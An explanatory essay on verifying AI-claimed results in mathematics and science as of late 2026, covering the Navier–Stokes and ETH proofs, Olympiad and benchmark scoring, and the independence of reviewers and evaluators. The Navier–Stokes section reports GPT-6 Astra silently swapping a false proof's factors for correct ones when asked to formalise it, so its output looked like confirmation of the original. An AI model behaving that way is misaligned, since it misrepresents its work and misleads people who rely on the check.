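Reports differ on whether the proof is right, partly because they refer to different kinds of checking. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) states that there was no refereed independent verification as of 12 September. On 22 September, NPR reported that mathematicians believed the proof because the Lean code had compiled, although several found the 166-page paper almost unreadable. In late September, Gusev and Bernal Neira called the result neither confirmed nor refuted, because mathematicians had not finished reviewing it.

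On 6 October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean code doesn't follow the written proof. One lemma in the written proof needs bounds on four extra derivatives to control a certain function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, an estimate and the argument for it differ. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but gives no assurance that the written proof is correct.

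They also show how such a mismatch can arise. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that by early November, Hansen thought the Lean code did represent a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

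The best evidence for the written argument is a two-part exposition by Lei and Ren, of Fudan University in Shanghai. The first part, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), calls OpenAI's work a major advance and constructs the collapsing vortex. The second, from 5 November, adds the pulses and completes the proof. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, but they simplify some steps and explain others with a new model, which they could hardly have done without following the argument closely. Both papers are preprints, however, and don't replace a referee's report.

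On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up with no outside force. If they are right, this also settles version C, because a force of zero is smooth. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, finds their general strategy clear but says the paper needs more work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released, and that no outsider had reported checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. This theorem, the stronger of the two, had therefore been checked less thoroughly.

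The dispute covers four results, and each has its own priority.

| Blowup result | First announced by | Checks reported by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 7 September | Lean proof |
| Euler, no force | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof; Alpöge, Buckmaster and a colleague have since written a readable proof of their own |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth force | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof; exposition by Lei and Ren |
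| Navier–Stokes, no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November | Lean proof, with the numerical certificate unreleased and the statement not yet confirmed by outsiders |

Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that mathematicians now use Lean proofs as time-stamps to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. A time-stamp shows that someone had a proof by a certain date, but not that a rival found another one independently. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Researchers who do should at least keep dated drafts and complete session records, so that an auditor knows what to look for in the company's data.

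### An enzyme system that others had studied for four years

On 23 September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

The group's statement raises a problem for the test of novelty, though it doesn't cast doubt on the biology. People may have known the result before it was published, in which case a literature search would have found nothing and the system's result would have looked new. The problem in the Erdős case was the reverse, because the solutions were in print but the database's owner didn't know of them.

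Claude's contribution depends on what the group told it. If the researchers had already worked out what the enzymes do, Claude may only have repeated or confirmed their conclusion. If they gave Claude puzzling data and it found the explanation, "helped to discover" would be fair, but the group should share the credit. An independent biologist could help settle which happened by comparing the group's laboratory notebooks with the full record of its conversations with Claude. Until that is done, the group's statement is a serious objection to Anthropic's claim but does not prove it false.

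### When the original authors reject the work

A result can be correct and new and still be poor research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents could not look up the answers because the work was unpublished. They did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the result in both case studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

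The original authors know which experiments would answer the question and which only appear to, because they have probably tried some of both. An outside reviewer could take months to learn as much. But the authors also have a stake, since their work would look less impressive if an AI system matched it in a few days. They may also mistake a different approach for a bad one. The tester can reduce this bias by having the authors write down beforehand what they would accept, and by asking a specialist who hasn't published on the question to judge the AI's work too. If the specialist rejects it for the same reasons, the authors' stake matters little.

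Two rejections are also weak evidence of how often such agents fail. Even if authors would accept half of the agents' results, they would reject both of the first two a quarter of the time. The study is better evidence that running experiments competently isn't enough to produce research a specialist would accept.

### What acceptance by peer reviewers shows

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. They accepted one of the three with an average score of 6.33 out of 10, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned.

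Sakana noted that workshops typically accept 60 to 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for the main conferences. Sakana's staff had picked the three papers from a larger set and judged that none met the standard of the main conference. The accepted paper credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author, which shows that reviewers can pass a paper with a plain error.

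The choice of judges matters here too. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors, accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions. That acceptance rate is lower than a typical workshop's, but AI models did much of the reviewing.

Acceptance is partly luck, even for human authors. When the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of their 2021 submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of those papers. The organisers estimated that a second round of reviewing would have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

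A paper's acceptance shows that a few reviewers found it plausible and interesting enough for the venue. Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, and they can recognise earlier work only if they know it or find it. They normally don't see the prompts and logs, so acceptance is almost no evidence of what the AI system contributed.

Peer review also relies on authors to check their papers first. Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of AI agents to make progress in several scientific fields, supplied no scientific ideas, and within weeks had more output than they could review. They found no major error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take months. If authors submit such papers unread, reviewers will be the first people to check them, and will have less time and fewer records than the authors had.

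### A checklist with separate verdicts

Each test should get its own dated verdict of "passed", "failed" or "not settled". The table applies this to OpenAI's proof of blowup with a smooth force, as of late November 2026. Contribution needs two rows because people can dispute both what the machine did without its operators and what it drew from outsiders' work.

| Test | Questions to ask | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Verdict |
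|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Has an outsider checked the statement? Has an outsider followed the argument? | Lean accepts the proof, and Hansen thinks the code represents a solution. Lei and Ren have reworked the written argument. | Passed for the theorem; not settled for the written proof until referees have reviewed it |
| Novelty | Who knows this problem best, and do they know of an earlier solution? | Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, welcomed it as a solution. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved this version. | Passed, with credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for earlier work on forced blowup |
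| Contribution: system or operators | Who chose the problem, the approach and the ideas to pursue? | People chose the problems, moved agents and guided the exchange of ideas. OpenAI credits the agents with the proof. | Passed for "agents found the proof under human direction", if OpenAI's account is accurate; failed for "the AI did it alone" |
| Contribution: other people's unpublished work | Could the system or its operators have seen it, and who has checked? | A rumour about the pair's work prompted the effort. OpenAI denies using the work itself. | Not settled |

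OpenAI could help settle the question in the last row by letting an independent auditor search its training data, prompts and agent logs for material from the pair's drafts.

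## Who may declare the result

An auditor who searched OpenAI's records for Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts would need competence, the ability to reach the right verdict, which here includes knowing what to look for. She would also need standing, the accepted right to announce a verdict that others will treat as settling the question.

The person best able to judge a result often lacks the authority to declare it. The vendor in the German contract example may employ the best judge of its translations, a bilingual lawyer who has seen thousands of the system's mistakes. The buyer would still want a second opinion, because the lawyer's employer profits if she approves the translation. The buyer's purchasing manager can't read German, but her acceptance of the translation binds her company.

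Standing to declare a result can come from a contract, a law, the rules of a competition, or a field's trust in certain people. Anyone can post a claim online without it, so readers have to check whether the person announcing a result has it.

### What independence requires

A judge who depends on the developer has less standing, however competent she is. To find out how independent she is, a reader can ask who chose her, who pays her, who supplied her information, who decides whether she may publish, and who can challenge her verdict.

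The choice of judges matters even if every judge is honest. Suppose 20 experts are qualified to judge a borderline result, and 5 of them would pass it. A panel of three drawn at random would pass it by majority vote about 14 per cent of the time. A developer that knows the experts' leanings can pick three of those five and guarantee a pass.

A judge who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and one who sees only the files the developer selected can't count the failed attempts. If the judge needs permission to publish, as METR did for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public may hear only about the successes.

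The right to challenge a verdict is of little use unless the challenger can see the output, the criterion and the judge's reasons.

### Judges chosen by the developer: the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of them and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Three former medallists had marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model. In that case, the Olympiad's own coordinators had marked the proofs.

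Former medallists are competent to mark Olympiad proofs, but the three who marked OpenAI's had neither the Olympiad's marking scheme, which the organisers don't publish, nor the right to award its medals. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without that scheme, since one deducted point would have turned gold into silver. His objection is sound, although he worked for a competitor. OpenAI could support the claim that three former medallists gave its proofs 35 points, but only the Olympiad could declare the result a gold.

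OpenAI published the proofs, so anyone who doubted the marks could read them. This is a substantial safeguard in mathematics, where a proof contains most of the evidence for its own correctness. A score announced without the proofs would have been much weaker evidence.

The official marks had limits too. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's score but said the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped. The coordinators had the authority to mark the answers, but nobody outside the companies had checked the conditions in which the systems produced them. Human contestants work under supervision, and their team leaders can dispute a mark with the coordinators and take an unresolved dispute further.

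In 2026, companies claimed perfect scores. The medal boundary doesn't affect such a claim, but a single deducted point would make it false, so it still matters who marked the proofs and which marking scheme they used.

### The benchmark's owner

The owner of a benchmark has a natural claim to decide what counts as a score on it. ARC Prize runs models itself on puzzles it hasn't published, and labels only those results as verified. It calls these puzzles semi-private because they have to be sent to a company's servers during the test.

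This arrangement lets a benchmark's owner test the version of a system that customers get, which a developer has little reason to do once an earlier version has passed. In December 2024 ARC Prize reported that a preview of OpenAI's model o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on its first benchmark, or 87.5 per cent with far more computing. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, ARC Prize tested it again, and it scored about 53 per cent at the medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that the released model differed from the one tested in December.

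The benchmark's owner also has a stake in the result. A benchmark becomes famous when a leading company announces a score on it, and ARC Prize's president appeared in OpenAI's own broadcast to present the o3 result. But ARC Prize has also published results that developers disliked, such as its two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which is evidence that it can act against that interest.

Epoch AI, which built the FrontierMath benchmark, did not at first fully disclose its relationship with OpenAI. On the day of the o3 broadcast, OpenAI said that the model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI disclosed in a revised version of its paper that OpenAI had supported the work. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more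 open, explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but it damaged Epoch AI's standing, because readers had thought it was independent and now had to rely on an unwritten promise between two parties with a shared interest. To address this, Epoch AI decided to withhold the solutions to a set of 50 problems from OpenAI. If a model scored much higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on these 50, that would suggest it had benefited from access to the answers.

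But fifty problems can reveal only a large gap. A model that solves 25 per cent of such problems on average would usually score between 13 and 37 per cent on fifty of them. A developer could therefore have gained several points from the solutions without anyone being able to tell.

In April 2025 Epoch AI ran its own test of the released o3 and reported a score of about 10 per cent. The lower score has innocent explanations, such as a different version of the model, less computing power and a changed selection of problems. But until then, OpenAI's own claim was the only evidence for the 25 per cent score.

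### A panel from the field: the exponential time hypothesis

When no competition or benchmark can establish a result, researchers in the field have to decide whether to accept it. In October 2026 three computer scientists agreed to help organise that process for a claim about one of their own ideas.

The claim concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a formula whose clauses contain at most three variables each. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, as the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2ᶜⁿ steps. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems rely on the ETH.

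On 26 October OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released its own within a day. OpenAI's proof gives an algorithm. In the version that Lean has checked, the exponent grows in proportion to n(log log n)²/√(log n), according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026). This exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm is eventually faster than 2ᶜⁿ for every fixed c > 0.

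*Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) cites an estimate that the advantage begins only at roughly 10²³⁸⁹ variables. That is about where (log log n)² falls below √(log n), if the logarithms are natural and the constant hidden in the bound is 1. The result matters to theorists, but at that size it changes nothing for anyone who runs such software.

The organisers of the review are Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They are about as competent as judges can be, and their sympathies differ. In an interview in The Standard (2026), Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo said he was less cheerful and would have preferred a human to find the proof. If a disappointed author and a vindicated sceptic reach the same verdict, their hopes are unlikely to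 explain it.

Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that academics criticised OpenAI for choosing the three reviewers itself instead of leaving the choice to the research community. It also reports that a team of three spent ten days making the proof more readable before its release. If those were the three reviewers, they are assessing a text they helped to improve.

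The three reviewers seem to have understood how their names could be used. In an open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, they told colleagues that their names might appear with OpenAI's release and invited others to take part. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they said nobody should take their involvement as certification. They also asked for all the raw data, and OpenAI agreed to publish it and to pay for a conference. The open invitation and public data do much to make up for the way OpenAI chose the reviewers, since any other expert who disagrees can read the same files and say so.

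In the latest report on the review, on 7 November, Alkan wrote that the three had not reached a verdict. By then the question had become much narrower. Volunteers had rerun both companies' Lean proofs with independent checkers. Neither company had formalised the step from its own model of a computer to the standard one, but outside researchers did so between 2 and 5 November. The reviewers still had to agree that the formal definitions match the textbook version of the hypothesis, and to check a slightly faster running time that OpenAI claims in its paper but didn't fully formalise. Even if that faster time is wrong, the slower one is enough to refute the hypothesis.

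Two days after the announcement, Computational Complexity called the hypothesis "toast", while saying that its author had not verified the proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs of their own. But Impagliazzo told Science that for him the result was "not 100% certain". These statements are compatible, because a blogger can reasonably treat a result as probably correct when two rival companies and two outsiders have each proved it, while a reviewer whose verdict others will cite should wait for the remaining checks.

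Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis, but that gives them no special right to decide whether it is false. Its definition is published, so anyone who can read it can compare it with the Lean code. Their authority comes from knowing where such comparisons go wrong, so they should support any verdict with reasons that others can check.

### A committee that kept the proof to itself

OpenAI announced its partial solution of the Yang–Mills problem on the same day, but handled it differently. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, describes the company's new plan to hand results to expert "shepherds". The shepherds for Yang–Mills were the five physicists, led by David Gross, who compared the Lean code with the problem. Only they had the written proof, and Hindustan Times reports that they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

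The committee included Arthur Jaffe, who with Edward Witten wrote the official description of the prize problem, so its competence was hardly in doubt. Its critics objected to the secrecy. OpenAI had already announced the proof, but nobody outside the committee could check the claim. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on Woit's blog, OpenAI's mathematics advisers called for the immediate release of the details.

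The committee released the material about a month after the announcement. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit reports that the physicists gave way to the controversy but defended the delay, arguing that they had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. Journals keep submissions confidential for the same reason, but they don't let an author announce a theorem to the press while only the referees have the proof. The physicists' argument would be good if OpenAI had also stayed silent.

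Woit also disputes part of the released text. OpenAI described that part as a completion of the standard theory of particle physics, but he says it lacks the Higgs field, an essential ingredient of the theory. He could raise this objection only because he could finally read the proof. He is a harsh critic who used the word "fraudulent", and the committee's own assessments of that part were incomplete, so his objection needs an answer from someone who has worked through the text.

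### The advisory group and its limits

On 21 September OpenAI announced, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems and that an outside group would help it deal with the results. OpenAI had approached some mathematicians about an advisory board, but they agreed with the company to form an independent body of nine instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Edward Witten and Ravi Vakil, who later posted Masullo's draft on the Riemann hypothesis.

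The group does well on most of the tests of independence. It chose its own final membership, takes no payment and publishes its recommendations on its own website. Hairer writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from a duty to keep confidential material confidential. He also acknowledges that nine people can't represent mathematicians' range of opinions and that companies can ignore the advice, and he expects companies to present it in ways that suit them.

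OpenAI and AGMAI also describe the group's job differently. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the group would review new results and help assess their significance. AGMAI says its purpose is to advise companies on how they deal with mathematicians, including how they present and release results. Someone who knows only OpenAI's version might assume from the group's existence that it has checked the mathematics. NPR reported that OpenAI also told the public in advance that the group would not advise it on the pace of its work.

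In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September after more than 600 mathematicians had replied to a survey, the group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they continue, it wants them to publish the following with each result:

- the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
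- how the company came to use AI on that problem
- a formal proof as far as possible, and a clear statement of what the formal proof covers
- for a batch of results, how many problems of comparable difficulty the model tried and failed to solve

The count of failures would address Tao's complaint that nobody knows the companies' success rates. The group also wants scholarly repositories that the companies don't control to hold the papers, and existing nonprofits to distribute any money the companies give for explaining the results. The expert's pay would then not depend on the company's opinion of her verdict, which few other arrangements are designed to ensure.

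The companies have followed the group's advice unevenly. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, writes that OpenAI released its large batch of results on 6 October on the group's recommendation. The group had also asked for papers in a normal mathematical style, with friendly introductions. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked on one of the problems, found the paper on it so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. Perhaps OpenAI's models could not write a better one, and the group had allowed for this possibility.

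The plan to use shepherds, who are reviewers chosen in advance, is a clearer case. Enter.co reports that a panel of mathematics advisers recommended against the practice because it gives a few people privileged access. One day later, OpenAI announced its three results with reviewers chosen this way. The plan may have been too far along to change, but the announcement confirms Hairer's point that an adviser has no power to stop a declaration.

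### A panel in a contract

Under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's board was to make that decision, so OpenAI could release itself from part of the contract. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

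A panel like this has strong authority over two companies but none over anyone else. Its criterion also has to suit the contract. According to press reports in 2024, an earlier agreement tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. A court could verify profits from accounts, but they are weak evidence of how general a system's intelligence is. If the panel had ruled that OpenAI had reached AGI, the companies would have had to change their payments, but researchers could still have disagreed with the ruling.

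The companies' October announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel, who would appoint its members or what definition they would apply. With billions of dollars at stake, each company would have had an interest in those choices. The obvious solution would have been to let each side appoint members and to add a neutral chair, as in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet.

In April 2026 the companies revised the agreement so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technical progress. A panel's verdict on AGI therefore no longer decides when the payments stop.

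### How law and standards define a qualified evaluator

Legislators and standards bodies have also had to specify what an evaluator must know and how independent of the company she must be. Their rules are mostly about whether a system is safe or a company complies with the law, not whether a system has solved a task.

Companies can show that they meet the AI Act by following the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that follow it should have their most capable models tested by independent outside evaluators as well as their own. An evaluator must have expertise in the particular risk, such as biological weapons, have technical skill and experience in testing models, and be able to keep information secure.

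The code exempts a company from using outside evaluators if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Such a search could realistically fail, since few people know both virology and model testing. But the company runs the search, so it should publish whom it asked and why it turned them down. A company that does use an outside evaluator normally chooses and pays them, so two of the tests of independence are not met.

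Under California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before doing AI audits that state law requires. The public could look them up on the register and report misconduct. A register makes auditors accountable by name, but it doesn't show that they can audit. An audit requirement such as the one in Illinois's SB 315 also depends on who qualifies as an auditor.

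The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, is stricter about who may assess. It covers bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, and requires them to show that their auditors are competent in AI as well as in auditing. It builds on a general standard for certifiers, under which a body that has advised a client on its management system must normally wait two years before certifying it. A software company with a poor product can still pass such an audit, because the certificate covers the company's procedures and not what a model can do.

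Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The access condition is sensible because an evaluator with no ties to a company may also be unable to see the model's logs.

These rules deal more with the evaluator's background than with the verdict. A novice could not have used the qualifications they require to tell whether Weber or Shaw was right about "gross negligence". Testing whether evaluators catch planted errors would add direct evidence of their competence, and the company under evaluation should not write the test.

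### When the best-informed experts work for the developer

Developers have good reasons for wanting to announce their own results. They alone can run an unreleased model, they know which settings impair it, and they hold the full record of its attempts. They are also faster than reviewers. According to Enter.co, OpenAI's model found the ETH proof on 16 October and Lean accepted it the next day, but the reviewers still had no verdict three weeks later. If OpenAI had waited for them, other researchers would have kept building on a hypothesis that the company had strong reason to think was false.

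The usual argument for outside judges is that they don't profit from a pass, but they may also know the field better. In a paper on multiplying matrices that OpenAI published on 24 November, Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed an intermediate step that would answer a question open since the early 1970s. The step is a proof that any circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs more logic gates than a fixed multiple of the list's length. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced this result, and that Zamir is unsure whether anyone there had noticed its importance. Specialists have yet to confirm the step, but if it holds, OpenAI may have published an important proof without recognizing it.

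Finding people who are both well informed and independent is getting harder. Alpöge works for Anthropic, the ETH reviewers are due to hold a conference funded by OpenAI, and a specialist who refuses all contact with the companies may never see the strongest models. Paturi told The Standard that such concentrated access raises questions about who can take part in research and who sets its direction. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, recommends lasting partnerships with companies, guided by the mathematics community. Excluding everyone with ties to the companies would leave panels with too little knowledge.

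Dividing the declaration is more practical. The developer can immediately announce what it observed, for example that Lean accepted a stated theorem, if it releases the files at the same time. But as Paturi put it, "A company's announcement cannot substitute for the community's assessment," so people who don't gain from the answer should decide whether the result solves the problem.

Experts with ties to the developer can advise the people who declare the result and explain the system to them if everyone knows about the ties, but they shouldn't hold the deciding vote. A rival's experts can help balance a panel, because Anthropic would gain from finding a hole in OpenAI's proof. They are a weaker safeguard when the claim is about AI in general, since both companies benefit if the public believes that AI can do research.
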